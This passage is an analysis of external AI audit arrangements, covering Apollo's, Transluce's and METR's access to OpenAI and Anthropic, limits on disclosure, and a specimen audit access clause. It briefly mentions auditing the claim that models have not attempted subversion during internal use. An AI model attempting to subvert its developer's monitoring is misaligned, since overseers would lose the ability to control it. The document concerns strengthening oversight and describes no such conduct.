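Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess claims, including the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single attempt would disprove that claim, so Apollo needs a complete set of flagged behaviours. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to check, because the most unfavourable transcripts may well also contain trade secrets.

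OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. An engineer who wanted to tell Apollo that his manager kept a test running after an alert would probably say nothing, because Apollo could not discuss it with him until OpenAI was involved.

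Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce may not publicly share results about purely internal models. Both sides intend to hold a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence decisions to release models, which would bring Transluce closer to auditing the company itself.

#### The objections and OpenAI's reasons

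Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. Without access to Slack, assessors will also miss safety concerns that staff raise only in chat. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for giving each assessor very different terms and for having the power, in many cases, to approve each member of an assessor's team. Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

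OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI describes its rules as a balance between deep access and needs such as security and confidentiality. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic fear that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion in October included barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having company employees watch them work.

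The fear of leaks is reasonable, and a ban on working for two developers at once would address part of it without hindering the evaluation much. Observers are harder to justify, because few employees would criticise a manager while a colleague listens. The rule on unapproved conversations is also harder to justify, because a confidentiality agreement already forbids Apollo's team to repeat a secret, whether or not the employee who revealed it was on a list. OpenAI itself backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). As introduced, that bill would give auditors a right of access to personnel.

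thezvi was fairly positive about the arrangements as a first step, since OpenAI had chosen credible partners and nobody had forced it to.

### Who controls the report

Excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 from its agreements on testing models before release show how much control a developer can have over what assessors disclose. One lets assessors use their work in research publications only if OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. Another defines confidential information to include almost anything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. Under that definition, an auditor would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that its contract let OpenAI withhold complaint files. A third excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a warning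 about a model would usually be out of date.

METR has disclosed working under such terms. Its 2025 review of how OpenAI had tested the open model gpt-oss for dangerous capabilities made 17 recommendations, and METR (2025) noted that a nondisclosure agreement had required OpenAI to approve the published account. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the check. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and wrote that nobody should therefore treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

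An informal understanding works while both sides are content with the findings, but it is weakest when a report would seriously damage the developer, because the developer then has the most reason to use its full legal power.

In October, Reuters reported a dispute over editorial control of what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control as recently as 5 October, although Amodei had rejected such control in September and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

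Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. New evaluators would therefore not be independent until Anthropic knew them, although readers need that independence from the first report.

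OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If the contracts reflect this, it would be a clear improvement on the terms METR had in June. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause is ordinary in business, but if it defines confidential information as broadly as OpenAI's excerpts do, the developer can block publication of most findings about its records.

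A developer and an external auditor can also share control over how findings are worded. When METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide.

### Why an auditor must be free to report gaps

An audit can still be useful when some evidence is kept secret, but concealing the fact that evidence is missing is much more harmful. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, two had a serious incident this year. Both withhold their incident logs from their auditors, and three others do the same for honest reasons. None of the auditors finds anything wrong in the records it receives.

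If the auditors can report gaps, the public sees five reports based on full logs and five in which the auditor discloses a missing log. The first five companies had no serious incident, and the chance that any one of the others had one is 40%. If the auditors cannot report gaps, the public sees ten equally reassuring reports. The chance that any one company had a serious incident is then 20%, the same as before the audits, even though five of the auditors saw full logs. The five companies that shared their logs also get no credit for doing so. In practice, some developers would hand over damaging logs, so the audits would be of some use, but a developer with something to hide could still withhold its log without consequence.

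Apollo's terms are the best published ones for disclosing the limits of an assessment. Its reports will list questions it could not assess, and it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may need OpenAI to attest to what an employee said before publishing it, but if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that, so readers will know that something is missing.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for this kind of disclosure, based on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation. Each report would describe the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the resources available to the auditor, the integrity of the process and any review of the findings. Readers could then see whether the developer had approved the text or chosen the interviewees.

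Disclosure does not force a developer to fix problems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". But customers, insurers and regulators can act on a developer's refusal only if they know about it.

### A specimen access clause

The clause below was written for this report and does not come from any existing contract. It assumes a yearly audit of how a developer handles complaints and incidents.

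1. "Records" means every complaint about safety, conduct or retaliation that reached the Developer by any route. It also means every alert, ticket, transcript, message and review about a failure or near-failure of a model, safeguard or process, whatever severity or category staff gave it.
2. Within five working days of signing, the Developer gives the Auditor the full complaint register and an index of all incident records for the audit period, including closed, merged and reclassified entries. It instructs its hotline provider to send its own log directly to the Auditor. It suspends automatic deletion of Records until the Auditor has reported.
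3. The Auditor alone chooses which Records to read in full.
4. The Auditor may interview any employee or contractor, and any former one who agrees, without a manager, lawyer or observer from the Developer present. The Developer releases them from conflicting confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, and does not ask what they said.
5. The hotline provider replaces complainants' names with codes that stay the same across files. The Auditor may learn a name only with that person's consent, and gives the Developer nothing that could identify a source.
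6. The Developer may withhold a legally privileged document if it lists the document's date, author, recipients, general subject and ground for privilege. It may not withhold the underlying facts, or a Record that staff made in the ordinary course of their work.
7. The Developer meets each request within five working days or gives a written reason for refusing. Silence counts as refusal.
8. Either side may take a refusal to a neutral person whom both chose before the audit and whom neither can dismiss alone. This person decides within five working days, and the decision binds both sides.
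9. The Auditor's public report lists every Record and interview that the Developer refused or could not provide, and explains how this limits the conclusions. The Developer may redact secrets from the list, but not the fact of a refusal. If either side ends the audit early, the Auditor publishes the list within 30 days.

The neutral person should normally decide disputes about privilege from the list in item 6 without opening the documents, because showing them to another outsider could waive the privilege.

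The next table compares the clause with what OpenAI and Anthropic have made public, though their contracts may contain further terms. Anthropic's column combines its September pledge with its existing arrangement with METR.

| Item | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Records covered | Monitoring records and flagged behaviours within agreed limits; no complaints | Access comparable to an employee's; METR's access excludes model architecture and other listed categories; no mention of complaints |
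| 2. Completeness | No full index; a promise to Apollo not to withhold data merely for being unfavourable | No published commitment |
| 3. Choice of sample | METR sets its own priorities within one training run; OpenAI selects the models that Apollo and Transluce see | Evaluators Anthropic has worked with control their methods; no specific right to choose records |
| 4. Private interviews | Apollo meets staff whom OpenAI approves | Evaluators may speak with staff; no published guarantee of privacy |
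| 5. Identity protection | None published; asking OpenAI to attest to a statement could expose its source | None published |
| 6. List of privileged documents | None published | None published; METR may not see privileged information |
| 7. Deadline | None published | None published |
| 8. Neutral person | None published | None published |
| 9. Reporting refusals | Apollo can list questions it could not assess and report a declined attestation | Known evaluators decide what to publish; Anthropic may approve reports by new ones |

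OpenAI comes closest to the clause on reporting refusals, at least in Apollo's case. Anthropic comes closest to the clause on interviews, since its staff may by default share information outside the listed categories with METR. Neither company has published anything like items 6 to 8, which cover a list of withheld documents, a deadline and an agreed referee. A developer worried about leaks would find these among the easiest to accept, because they would not require it to reveal any trade secrets.
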